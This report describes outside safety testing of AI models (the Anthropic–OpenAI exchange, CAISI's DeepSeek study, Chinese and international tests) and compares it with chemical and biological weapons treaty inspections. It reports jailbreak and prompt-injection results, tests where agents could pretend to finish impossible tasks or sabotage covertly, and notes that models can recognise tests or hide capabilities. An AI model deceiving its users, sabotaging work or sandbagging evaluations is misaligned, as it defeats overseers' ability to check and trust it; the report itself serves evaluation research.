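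OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were very good at keeping to their original instructions when a user tried to override them. They did worse than o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. But after reading the answers from one jailbreak test, OpenAI's staff attributed most of the gap to mistakes by the automatic grader. On factual questions without web access, Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the time. It therefore made few false statements, but in a test about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers.

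OpenAI also ran 13 simulated situations, 100 times each, to see whether models would deceive the people they worked for. In one, an agent with an impossible programming task could pretend to have finished it. The two companies' models did about equally well overall. In any one situation, though, a model that never deceived anyone in 100 runs could still do so up to about 3% of the time.

### Is a rival a good judge?

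A competitor has a reason to exaggerate another company's faults, so Anthropic's favorable evaluation of o3 is more believable than its criticism of GPT-4.1. Each company also knew the other was about to publish a report on its models, which may have discouraged unfair attacks but could equally have encouraged leniency.

The companies' unfamiliarity with each other's models was probably a bigger problem than malice. Anthropic had built its testing software for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use mistakes in about 6% of transcripts. In a separate test of hidden sabotage, the Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of that difference to how well the models could use Anthropic's software, which did not preserve their hidden reasoning between turns. OpenAI had developed most of its deception tests against one of its own models, so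 the tests may have missed weaknesses particular to Claude. Both companies warned against using the results as a ranking.

The exercise could not have stopped a release, because the models were already public. Each company said its next model had improved on some of the problems, but the evidence came from the company's own tests.

The two companies do not appear to have published a second exchange. Bowman and colleagues expected such closely coordinated work to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because it took so much organising. They thought publishing the test materials would reach more evaluators. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a version of its automated auditor, which it had tried on 14 models from several developers. Anyone can now repeat this kind of test on a rival's model, though without the relaxed filters.

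Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's special access soon afterwards in a dispute over Anthropic's terms of use. According to TechCrunch, the access belonged to a different OpenAI team, and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the two events were unrelated. The dispute still illustrates a difficulty, because a company can use the same access to test a rival's model for safety or to study it as a competing product.

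### What outsiders can learn from open weights

Outsiders can test most of DeepSeek's models, and many of Alibaba Cloud's Qwen models, without such an agreement because the companies publish the weights. Anyone who downloads a model gets white-box access to it, can run it as often as their computers allow, and can publish whatever they find. The developer can't cut off their access or change the model halfway through a trial.

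The cost of computers constrains evaluation. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes when stored at one byte each. That is slightly more than the combined memory of eight standard 80-gigabyte AI chips. A university team with permission to run 30,000 tests may therefore be unable to afford them.

Even with the weights, outsiders can't see most of the training data, the internal test results, the logs of what users ask, or how the developer uses unreleased models in its own work. In Charnock and colleagues' terms, they get AL3 access to the model but perhaps only AL1 information about it. Alibaba also keeps some of its strongest models closed, including Qwen3-Max, so outsiders can test those only through an interface it controls.

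Evaluators get the weights on the same day as everyone else, including criminals, so the timing is worse than in pre-deployment testing. If the evaluators find a serious danger a month later, they can warn people, but the developer cannot recall the copies.

### CAISI's verdict on DeepSeek

The Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models on 30 September 2025. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* reports that the centre compared R1, the updated R1-0528 and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. The centre concluded that DeepSeek lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

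BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* gives the main numbers:

- Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker.
- DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests in a jailbreak test, compared with 8% for the American models.
- DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often.
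- One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.

The jailbreak gap is too large to be due to chance, but it may not come entirely from training. GPT-5 and Opus 4 are available only as hosted services, whose filters can block a harmful answer. A downloaded copy of a DeepSeek model has no such filters unless the user adds them. The gap still matters to a business choosing a model, but it is weaker evidence of which company trains its models more carefully.

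CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though behind the best American ones.

### The objection that a rival government was the judge

CAISI called the Chinese models "adversary AI", according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025). Trump had ordered the evaluation two months earlier in his AI Action Plan. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick called relying on such models "dangerous and shortsighted", according to Ticong's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (2025). His department also promotes American technology exports, so it had an interest in DeepSeek doing badly. When other governments restricted DeepSeek's app earlier in 2025, China's foreign ministry accused them of overstretching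 the concept of national security.

Other evidence supports the results on security. In January 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful prompts on R1, and all 50 worked. Cisco sells security products, so it had an interest in the result, but DeepSeek has also acknowledged that people can jailbreak R1. The same researchers jailbroke Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B in 96% of attempts, so the weakness was not unique to Chinese models.

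CAISI's broader conclusions are less well supported. The choice of 19 benchmarks affects which models seem to be ahead, and a count of Communist Party narratives measures political content rather than cyberattack risk. Critics can download the DeepSeek models and repeat the security tests, which is a better check on bias than any promise of neutrality. They can't do this with the unreleased American models that CAISI tests, especially now that the centre has stopped publishing.

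### Testing inside China

Before a company offers a chatbot to the Chinese public, it generally has to assess the model's security and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The regulator's officials also test models themselves. Under a 2024 technical standard, assessors ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones.

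The questions cover 31 kinds of risk, from discrimination and breaches of privacy to content that violates "core socialist values". The test gives the state a legal power over releases that neither Britain nor the US federal government has. But a model could pass and still be able to find software flaws or help a trained biologist, because the test mainly concerns what a chatbot says to the public. Chinese authorities have begun to pay more attention to such dangers. A national framework published in September 2025 discusses weapons and loss of control, though it does not bind companies.

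In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments organised by an industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for serious risks and be more open about them. The commitments are voluntary and resemble those that Western developers made in Seoul seven months earlier.

The alliance works under the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body within the industry ministry. CAICT also tests models. In 2025, the developer Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had given CAICT a helpful-only model with no limit on queries, and that evaluators could publish without Z.ai's approval after release. On paper, those terms are better than most American ones. But the stated subject was only "general safety issues", and a ministry's research body may have reasons not to embarrass a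 leading Chinese company.

China's closest counterpart to UK AISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in February 2025. It is a network of existing bodies, including CAICT, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory. Later that year, researchers writing for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found that the association mainly represented China in discussions abroad and did little testing at home. Some members do test frontier risks. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of Chinese and American models on cyberattacks, biology, persuasion and other dangers, and reported that no model had crossed the laboratory's red lines.

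### Nature's reviewers examine R1

*Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model in September 2025 after eight experts had reviewed it, and released their reports alongside the paper. R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review.

The reviewers asked for more detail about the training data and about safety, and DeepSeek supplied some of it. In the published version, DeepSeek compares R1's safety with that of other models and rates it as moderate when no additional filters are used. DeepSeek also denied that it had deliberately trained R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI's models. The reviewers could question this denial, but they had no access to the company's records to check it.

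Peer review required DeepSeek to explain its methods to reviewers it had not chosen, and no American developer had done as much for a leading model. But the paper came out eight months after R1, when DeepSeek had already released newer versions, and the reviewers could not have delayed R1's release.

### Comparing the companies' outside testing

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI. Twice a year it asks a panel of experts to grade the leading developers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, and the December 2025 edition set out what each company had disclosed about testing by outsiders before release:

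| Developer | December 2025 edition | July 2026 edition | Risk assessment grade, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | UK AISI and Apollo | UK AISI | C+ |
| OpenAI | Nine organisations, including METR, CAISI and UK AISI | Apollo, SecureBio, Irregular, CAISI and UK AISI, plus individual testers | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Unnamed organisations | Apollo, Dreadnode and Vaultis | C+ |
| Meta | None mentioned | Eight organisations, including Apollo, Irregular and SecureBio | D+ |
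| xAI | Unnamed organisations | None specified | D- |
| Z.ai | CAICT | None | F |
| DeepSeek | None mentioned | None mentioned | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | None mentioned | None mentioned | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | None mentioned | F |

Meta improved most, going from no disclosed testers to eight. Z.ai did worse than before, telling the institute that it had commissioned no outside testing of GLM-5 before release. The July survey had more detailed questions about evaluators' ties to the company, so part of the change may be due to how Z.ai understood them.

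Counting testers can be misleading. OpenAI had more testers than Anthropic in both editions, but many OpenAI staff had begun using the model before outside testing ended. Meta finished its outside tests before broad internal use. In the July edition, Google and OpenAI each gave their testers at most three weeks. Google also pays its testers and writes the public summary of their findings.

### How to read the grades

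The July panel gave Anthropic an overall grade of C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai each got a D-, while DeepSeek fell from a D to an F. xAI and the French company Mistral also failed, so nationality does not explain the failing grades.

Seven experts set the grades, though not all of them graded every subject, and the institute averaged their marks. The experts could weigh the evidence as they liked, so small differences in score mean little. OpenAI scored 2.28, just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. The July edition lists the company's grade as C in the table and C+ in the text.

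The institute's views also affect what it measures. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement against building superintelligence, which the institute had organised. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. If all ten indicators in their section counted equally, these two would make up about 3% of the overall grade, which is too little to explain the gap between Anthropic and DeepSeek.

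The dependence on public evidence matters more. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it or easily distinguish poor safety from poor disclosure. DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't answer the survey, and an F may partly reflect tests they ran but never described. The institute briefed its seven graders on Chinese regulation to reduce this bias, and one of them, Yi Zeng, heads a safety institute in Beijing. The evidence also stops on 3 June 2026, before the summer's break-ins and the September pledges.

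The evidence sheets are more useful than the letter grades they support, because a reader who disagrees with the institute's politics can still use them to check whether a company named its testers and let them publish.

### Joint tests by national institutes

National institutes have tested models together more often than companies have. The American and British institutes jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and a network of institutes has run three rounds of joint exercises since November 2024. China is not a member of the network, whose founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

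The institutes first tested Llama 3.1 405B, which all of them could download, and found that small differences in method changed the results. They then tested two models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, and found that safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English. In a third exercise, they tested agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyber skills. The network has since published a list of recommended practices and open questions for evaluators, according to NIST.

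These exercises mostly improved testing methods and did not determine whether anyone could release a model. But if friendly governments can get different results from the same model, rivals that want to agree on a danger threshold would first have to agree on how to run the test.

### Has the US-China dialogue met?

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI under their trade mechanism in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, to discuss the risks of AI, but that meeting did not lead to regular ones.

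During Xi Jinping's state visit later in September, the governments agreed to establish a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They planned the next round for November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). In a speech reported on 11 November, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as saying that the two sides "expect to exchange best practices" for testing advanced models before release. The article does not mention a November meeting, so it is unclear whether that round has taken place.

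Exchanging practices is a modest goal, since each government could describe how it tests models without giving the other access to one. The incident channel may be more useful in the near term. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network during a test, a quick explanation could stop Beijing from treating the break-in as a deliberate attack.

### The arguments over cooperation

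Supporters argue that some dangers threaten both countries, whichever one builds the model. A group of Chinese and Western scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, made this case in Shanghai in July 2025 and called for international cooperation to keep advanced AI under human control. Bessent is more cautious and wants to protect both countries from possible risks and prevent misunderstandings while they compete.

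American opponents of evaluation with China worry most about giving away capabilities. A good cyber evaluation contains realistic attacks, and the prompts that bring out a model's best performance would also help someone misuse it. Access to a model also creates a risk of distillation, in which a company trains its own model on a rival model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using fake accounts to distill Claude through more than 16 million exchanges, about 150,000 of which it attributed to DeepSeek. Limits on queries would reduce this risk and could still allow some evaluations. Anthropic's main test of OpenAI's models needed only about 26,000 answers from each, although a search for rare behaviour can need far more.

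Visits to developers also create a risk of espionage, because a government could put an intelligence officer on the visiting team. Chinese officials worry that the United States uses safety and security to justify holding back Chinese companies. An American finding against DeepSeek could support new restrictions, so the company has little reason to volunteer its internal records.

Each side can also complain that the other shares less. American developers publish long safety reports, while DeepSeek and Alibaba publish no full safety framework. But Americans can download DeepSeek's weights, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China.

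These risks depend on what the two sides share. In 2025 Ben Bucknall and colleagues compared areas of safety research by whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or create chances to do harm. They judged shared protocols and verification methods among the more suitable areas. That seems right for evaluation too, since American and Chinese institutes could run the same harmless tests on one open-weight model from each country and compare results without revealing secrets. Tests of hacking or weapons knowledge are much harder to share, and checking what developers keep on their own computers would require something closer to the inspections that chemical companies accept under an international treaty.

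## Chemical and biological weapons treaties and industry inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and bans chemical weapons. Companies in its 193 member countries must admit foreign inspectors if they make certain chemicals in large enough amounts. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans germ and toxin weapons but has no inspectors. Its members spent more than six years negotiating an inspection system before the talks collapsed in 2001.

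Both sets of negotiators had to work out how a company could convince inspectors, some of them from competitors' home countries, that it made no weapons without revealing how it made its products.

### Why chemical companies helped to write the rules

Many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ink and mustard gas. A ban that ignored commercial factories would have been easy to evade, so manufacturers could expect rules for their plants whether or not they helped to write them.

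At first the manufacturers disagreed about inspections, partly because of trade secrets. They also had a reputation to protect, since the press had linked European companies to Libya's attempts to make chemical weapons. In 1989 they met 70 governments at a conference in Australia and issued a joint statement backing the effort to ban chemical weapons. An Australian delegate called it the first statement the world's chemical industry had ever made on anything, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*.

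American companies also had money at stake, because the treaty restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that stay out. The head of the Chemical Manufacturers Association warned senators in a letter that the industry could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in overseas sales. The Federation of American Scientists, which supported the treaty, quotes the letter in *Business backs the CWC*.

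The association's members held more than 90% of American capacity to produce basic chemicals. The association helped write the rules on inspections and confidential information, and ran seven full trial inspections at chemical plants, according to FAS's *Industry, business support CWC*. Governments also ran trials, including one that Australia reported in 1992. The trials tested whether inspectors could verify that a plant made only what it declared, and how much they had to see to do so.

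The National Center for Public Policy Research's *The Case Against the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), however, claimed that trial inspections sponsored by the US government suggested that companies would lose secrets. It put the number of American companies facing new reporting rules at as many as 8,000, while supporters put it at about 2,000. Both sides were campaigning, but the manufacturers, who had the most to lose if the opponents were right, still backed the treaty after running their own trials.

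### Managed access

Managed access is a set of rules that lets inspectors check compliance with the treaty while the site protects unrelated secrets. A site can put away papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit chemical analysis to whether a listed substance is present. If it has many similar rooms, the inspectors can pick a few at random. The treaty lists these methods for challenge inspections, which one member government can demand at short notice in another's territory. Sites can protect secrets in similar ways during routine inspections.

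Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues (2000) explain in *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* that, under these rules, the inspectors and the host negotiate what the inspectors will do and see. The host may withhold something to protect a secret, but it must then make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question another way. For example, if the inspectors want to know whether a reactor is making a banned substance, the company could keep the reactor covered and let them test what comes out of it.

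AI evaluators would benefit if developers had the same duty to prove the point in question by other means when they withhold data. Press accounts of the terms between OpenAI and Apollo, for example, mention no general obligation of this kind.

### One routine inspection

Suppose a factory makes 50 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year for ink. The treaty puts thiodiglycol in the middle of its three lists of chemicals, Schedule 2, which covers substances that pose a significant risk but have some commercial use. An inspection goes roughly as follows:

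1. The company declares its production to its own government every year, because it makes more than one tonne. The government passes the declaration to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspection body in The Hague. Above ten tonnes, the site is open to routine inspection.
2. The OPCW gives the government at least 48 hours' notice before the team reaches the site. Plants that make less worrying chemicals get 120 hours.
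3. Staff brief the inspectors for up to three hours on the plant, its products and its safety rules.
4. The inspectors walk through the plant. They compare the equipment with the declaration and look for anything the declared process does not need, such as unusually heavy protection against leaks.
5. They check the records. If the company bought enough raw material for 80 tonnes but can account for only 50, it has to explain the difference.
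6. They may ask for a sample. Their instrument can run in a "blinded" mode, in which its software reports only matches with chemicals relevant to the treaty and hides everything else in the sample.
7. They give the company and its government their preliminary findings in writing within a day of finishing. The inspection itself can last up to 96 hours, or longer if both sides agree.

The inspectors report on a standard form, so a company knows in advance what the report will cover. The UK government (2016) included the form in its guide for British plants, which also gives separate advice on preparing for each type of inspection.

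The OPCW planned 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, the number it carried out each year before the pandemic. The Indian delegation's *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), which gives these figures, urged the organisation to keep to the higher number. Members have declared roughly 5,000 sites open to inspection, so 210 visits cover about one in 24. The OPCW inspects the riskiest plants more often, so an ordinary plant is likely to wait decades between visits.

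### What the chemical inspectors missed

By 2023 inspectors had verified the destruction of all the chemical weapons stockpiles that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. But routine inspections cover only declared sites, and a government that wants chemical weapons can make them somewhere else.

Syria joined the treaty in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and declared 23 sites. The OPCW oversaw the destruction of what Syria had declared. Its investigators later blamed the Syrian air force for further attacks with sarin and chlorine. In January 2026 the OPCW published its fifth report on who had used chemical weapons in Syria, according to CBW Events' *OPCW institutional documents*.

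After Syria's government fell in December 2024, the new government let inspectors look for the rest of the country's chemical weapons programme. According to the OPCW (2026), more than 100 locations may have been involved. Inspectors had visited 20 of them since March 2025, and the Syrian authorities had handed over more than 50,000 pages of documents. At that pace, inspectors would need about four more years to visit every location.

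Challenge inspections were supposed to cover undeclared sites, but no government requested one in the treaty's first 25 years. Governments may have feared that an inspection that found nothing would clear a guilty country, or that the accused country would retaliate by requesting one in return.

### A biological treaty without inspectors

When governments negotiated the biological weapons treaty in 1972, many thought these weapons had little military use, so a weak agreement seemed good enough. Members monitor one another's compliance. A government that suspects another of a violation can raise the matter with that government or ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but any of the Council's five permanent members can veto the request.

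The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then built a huge secret weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992. The discovery of the Soviet and Iraqi programmes persuaded governments in 1995 to start negotiating a protocol, a legally binding addition to the treaty.

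The draft protocol had three main parts. Every year, countries would declare the sites most relevant to the treaty. Inspectors would make routine visits to some of those sites, either at random or to clear up a question about a declaration. If one country accused another of a violation, a council of member states would decide whether to investigate. Supporters expected the organisation implementing the protocol to need about 200 staff, less than half as many as the OPCW.

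### What the drug companies objected to

American drug companies accepted annual declarations and investigations of suspected violations but opposed the routine visits. Seachrist reported in BioWorld Today that three trade associations had written to the Clinton administration objecting to visits to follow up on questions about declarations. The associations called such a visit a "low-hurdle challenge inspection". It could bring a company the same bad publicity as an accusation, and a knowledgeable inspector might learn something useful to a competitor.

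The companies also doubted that the visits would catch anyone. A weapons maker with advance notice could flush its equipment with bleach. Even an honest declaration could be wrong, because the number of fermenters in a plant might change from day to day. If every discrepancy could lead to a visit, companies would have a reason to declare as little as possible.

The fear about secrets was reasonable, because a single strain of bacteria can represent much of a company's investment and an inspector could take a living sample far more easily than a chemical reactor. Klotz and colleagues, who came from the drug industry and FAS, proposed that each site's manager, rather than the government, decide what inspectors could see. The two groups agreed on this and on managed access, but FAS considered routine visits essential and the industry did not think they were worth the risk.

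Trial visits could have tested both positions. Britain and Brazil ran a joint trial in 1996, and British officials held practice inspections at drug plants. They reported that inspectors could learn a good deal while the sites protected their secrets. But these hosts had volunteered and had no cheating to hide, so the trials were weak evidence that visits would catch violations. American companies had much less practice. In 1999 a bill in Congress proposed trial visits, but CSIS, a Washington think tank, was still asking industry experts to plan trials in 2004, three years after the talks had collapsed.

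### Why the United States said no

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, gave several reasons for rejecting the draft and said that no changes could rescue it (*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001).

The main objection to the biological weapons protocol was that the chemical treaty was the wrong model for it. Ingredients for chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive, and it is more economical to make them in a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment. An undeclared plant of that kind is suspicious in itself. By contrast, almost any sizeable biology laboratory could do some weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands or tens of thousands of relevant sites. The protocol would have covered an almost random selection of them, and inspectors would have visited a random selection of those, mostly in countries unlikely to be building weapons.

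Mahley also said the protocol would endanger trade secrets and American research on defending against biological weapons. A drug plant's total capacity can reveal how large a market its owner expects, and even the layout of its machines may be valuable. If the owner covered these things up, a rival could claim the owner had something to hide.

The rejection angered much of the world. Pearson, Dando and Sims record in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* that more than 50 of the roughly 55 countries in the talks had just backed the text as the basis for a final decision. The Acronym Institute reported that some diplomats suspected certain delegations of endorsing the text to "score cheap points" because they expected the Americans to reject it.

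Ward (2004) argues in *The BWC Protocol* that the talks would have failed anyway. Russia wanted a laboratory to count as innocent if it held less than a set quantity of germs, a rule that could have protected a weapons programme. Russia and China wanted to drop investigations of suspicious disease outbreaks. Iran insisted on weaker export controls, and Pakistan wanted the right to refuse an investigation on national security grounds. In May 2001 a group that included China, Iran and Pakistan called for a return to the older, unresolved draft.

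Ward was deputy head of the American delegation until early 2001, so he had a reason to spread the blame. But the demands he describes appear in the negotiating papers he cites. The talks ran by consensus, so any one country could block a decision.

### The talks in 2026

Members returned to the subject in 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the treaty. By the end of its August 2026 session, negotiators had agreed on 93.5% of the group's draft report, formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). A deal is further off than that figure suggests, because the agreed parts bind nobody until members adopt the whole report, and the rest includes old disputes over export controls and sanctions.

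The United States has questioned wording about "legally-binding" verification, and members have not agreed whether any future arrangement could bind them. The draft would create another group to discuss verification, so even full agreement on it would not by itself establish inspections. The working group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a conference of all members in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal the process "risks imploding".

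### Industry, technology or politics

The main American drug and biotechnology associations supported the chemical weapons treaty, according to FAS's *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*. Their support for a treaty depended on the inspections it proposed. Their opposition to the proposed biological weapons inspections made American approval harder, but it is unlikely to have decided the outcome, since they had no power over Russia, China or Iran.

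The technical difference between chemical and biological weapons explains more. An army needs tonnes of a chemical agent, while a few kilograms of a biological one could sicken or kill thousands of people. Ward points out that a weapons maker could grow that much from a starter culture within days, perhaps in a single room. In Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors had far greater powers than the protocol would have given inspectors, and still took four years to get the government to admit making biological weapons. They made progress partly by checking records, which showed that Iraq had imported tonnes more of the nutrients used to grow bacteria than its hospitals needed.

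Technical difficulty can't explain every dispute, however. Investigators can often learn a lot from an outbreak. At Sverdlovsk, American and Russian scientists later showed that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military site. Russia and China nevertheless opposed such investigations, which suggests that they feared what inspectors might find. The United States also had secret biodefence projects to protect, which The New York Times revealed in September 2001. One of them had built a model of a Soviet germ bomb.

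State interests therefore seem to have been decisive, and the technical problem seems to have made it easier to abandon the talks. When governments finished the chemical treaty in 1992, Washington and Moscow had already agreed to destroy most of their chemical weapons, so inspections threatened little that either still wanted. In the biological talks, several important countries expected to lose from inspections, and no government could assure the others that inspectors would detect cheating.

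### What writers on AI take from the treaties

*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) concludes from the weapons treaties that an AI agreement would need strong verification, perhaps including on-site inspections and access to code and data centres. It says the OPCW's power to carry out challenge inspections has been crucial to the chemical treaty's effectiveness. Nobody used that power in 25 years, which makes the claim hard to accept, though the threat alone may have deterred some governments.

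*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) relies mainly on nuclear agreements, because they offer more than 50 years of experience. It focuses on AI development that needs very large numbers of specialised chips, where checking looks relatively practical. Training a frontier model resembles making chemical weapons in that both need large sites with recognisable equipment.

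A finished model is more like a bacterial culture, because it is small and easy to copy. The weights of DeepSeek's R1 fit on a single portable drive, and someone with a copy needs far fewer chips to run the model than DeepSeek needed to train it. Inspectors can verify that a country has destroyed its declared mustard gas, but they can't confirm that a developer has deleted every copy of a model. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) adds that better algorithms, fine-tuning and open models probably make hardware controls insufficient to prevent misuse. It also lists the biological treaty among those with third-party verification, which is true only if an appeal to the Security Council counts as verification.

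A developer can also fine-tune a model within hours of an inspection, whereas a company would need weeks or months to rebuild a chemical plant. Inspectors could record a cryptographic hash of the model's weights, a short code that changes if any weight changes. If they could see what the developer's computers were running, they could later use the hash to check that it was still the model they had tested. The hash would not help them find a second model on a computer they didn't know about, which is the kind of problem the OPCW had in Syria.

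Negotiators would also need to agree on thresholds. Ten tonnes of thiodiglycol means the same thing in every country and every year. For AI, the EU and Illinois already use different thresholds for training computation, and as methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with less computation. Governments could still use a computation threshold to decide which developers to inspect, but they should not treat everything below it as safe, because that would create the kind of exemption Russia sought for small quantities of germs.

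The OPCW's blinded instrument is probably the most useful precedent for testing models across borders. A developer could run another country's secret test on a sealed computer that released only the score, so neither side would see the other's material. The US-China dialogue has so far aimed only at exchanging testing practices. A sealed test would require much more trust, because both governments would have to rely on the computer. The score would also be weaker evidence than a chemical match, because a model can recognise a test or hide what it can do.
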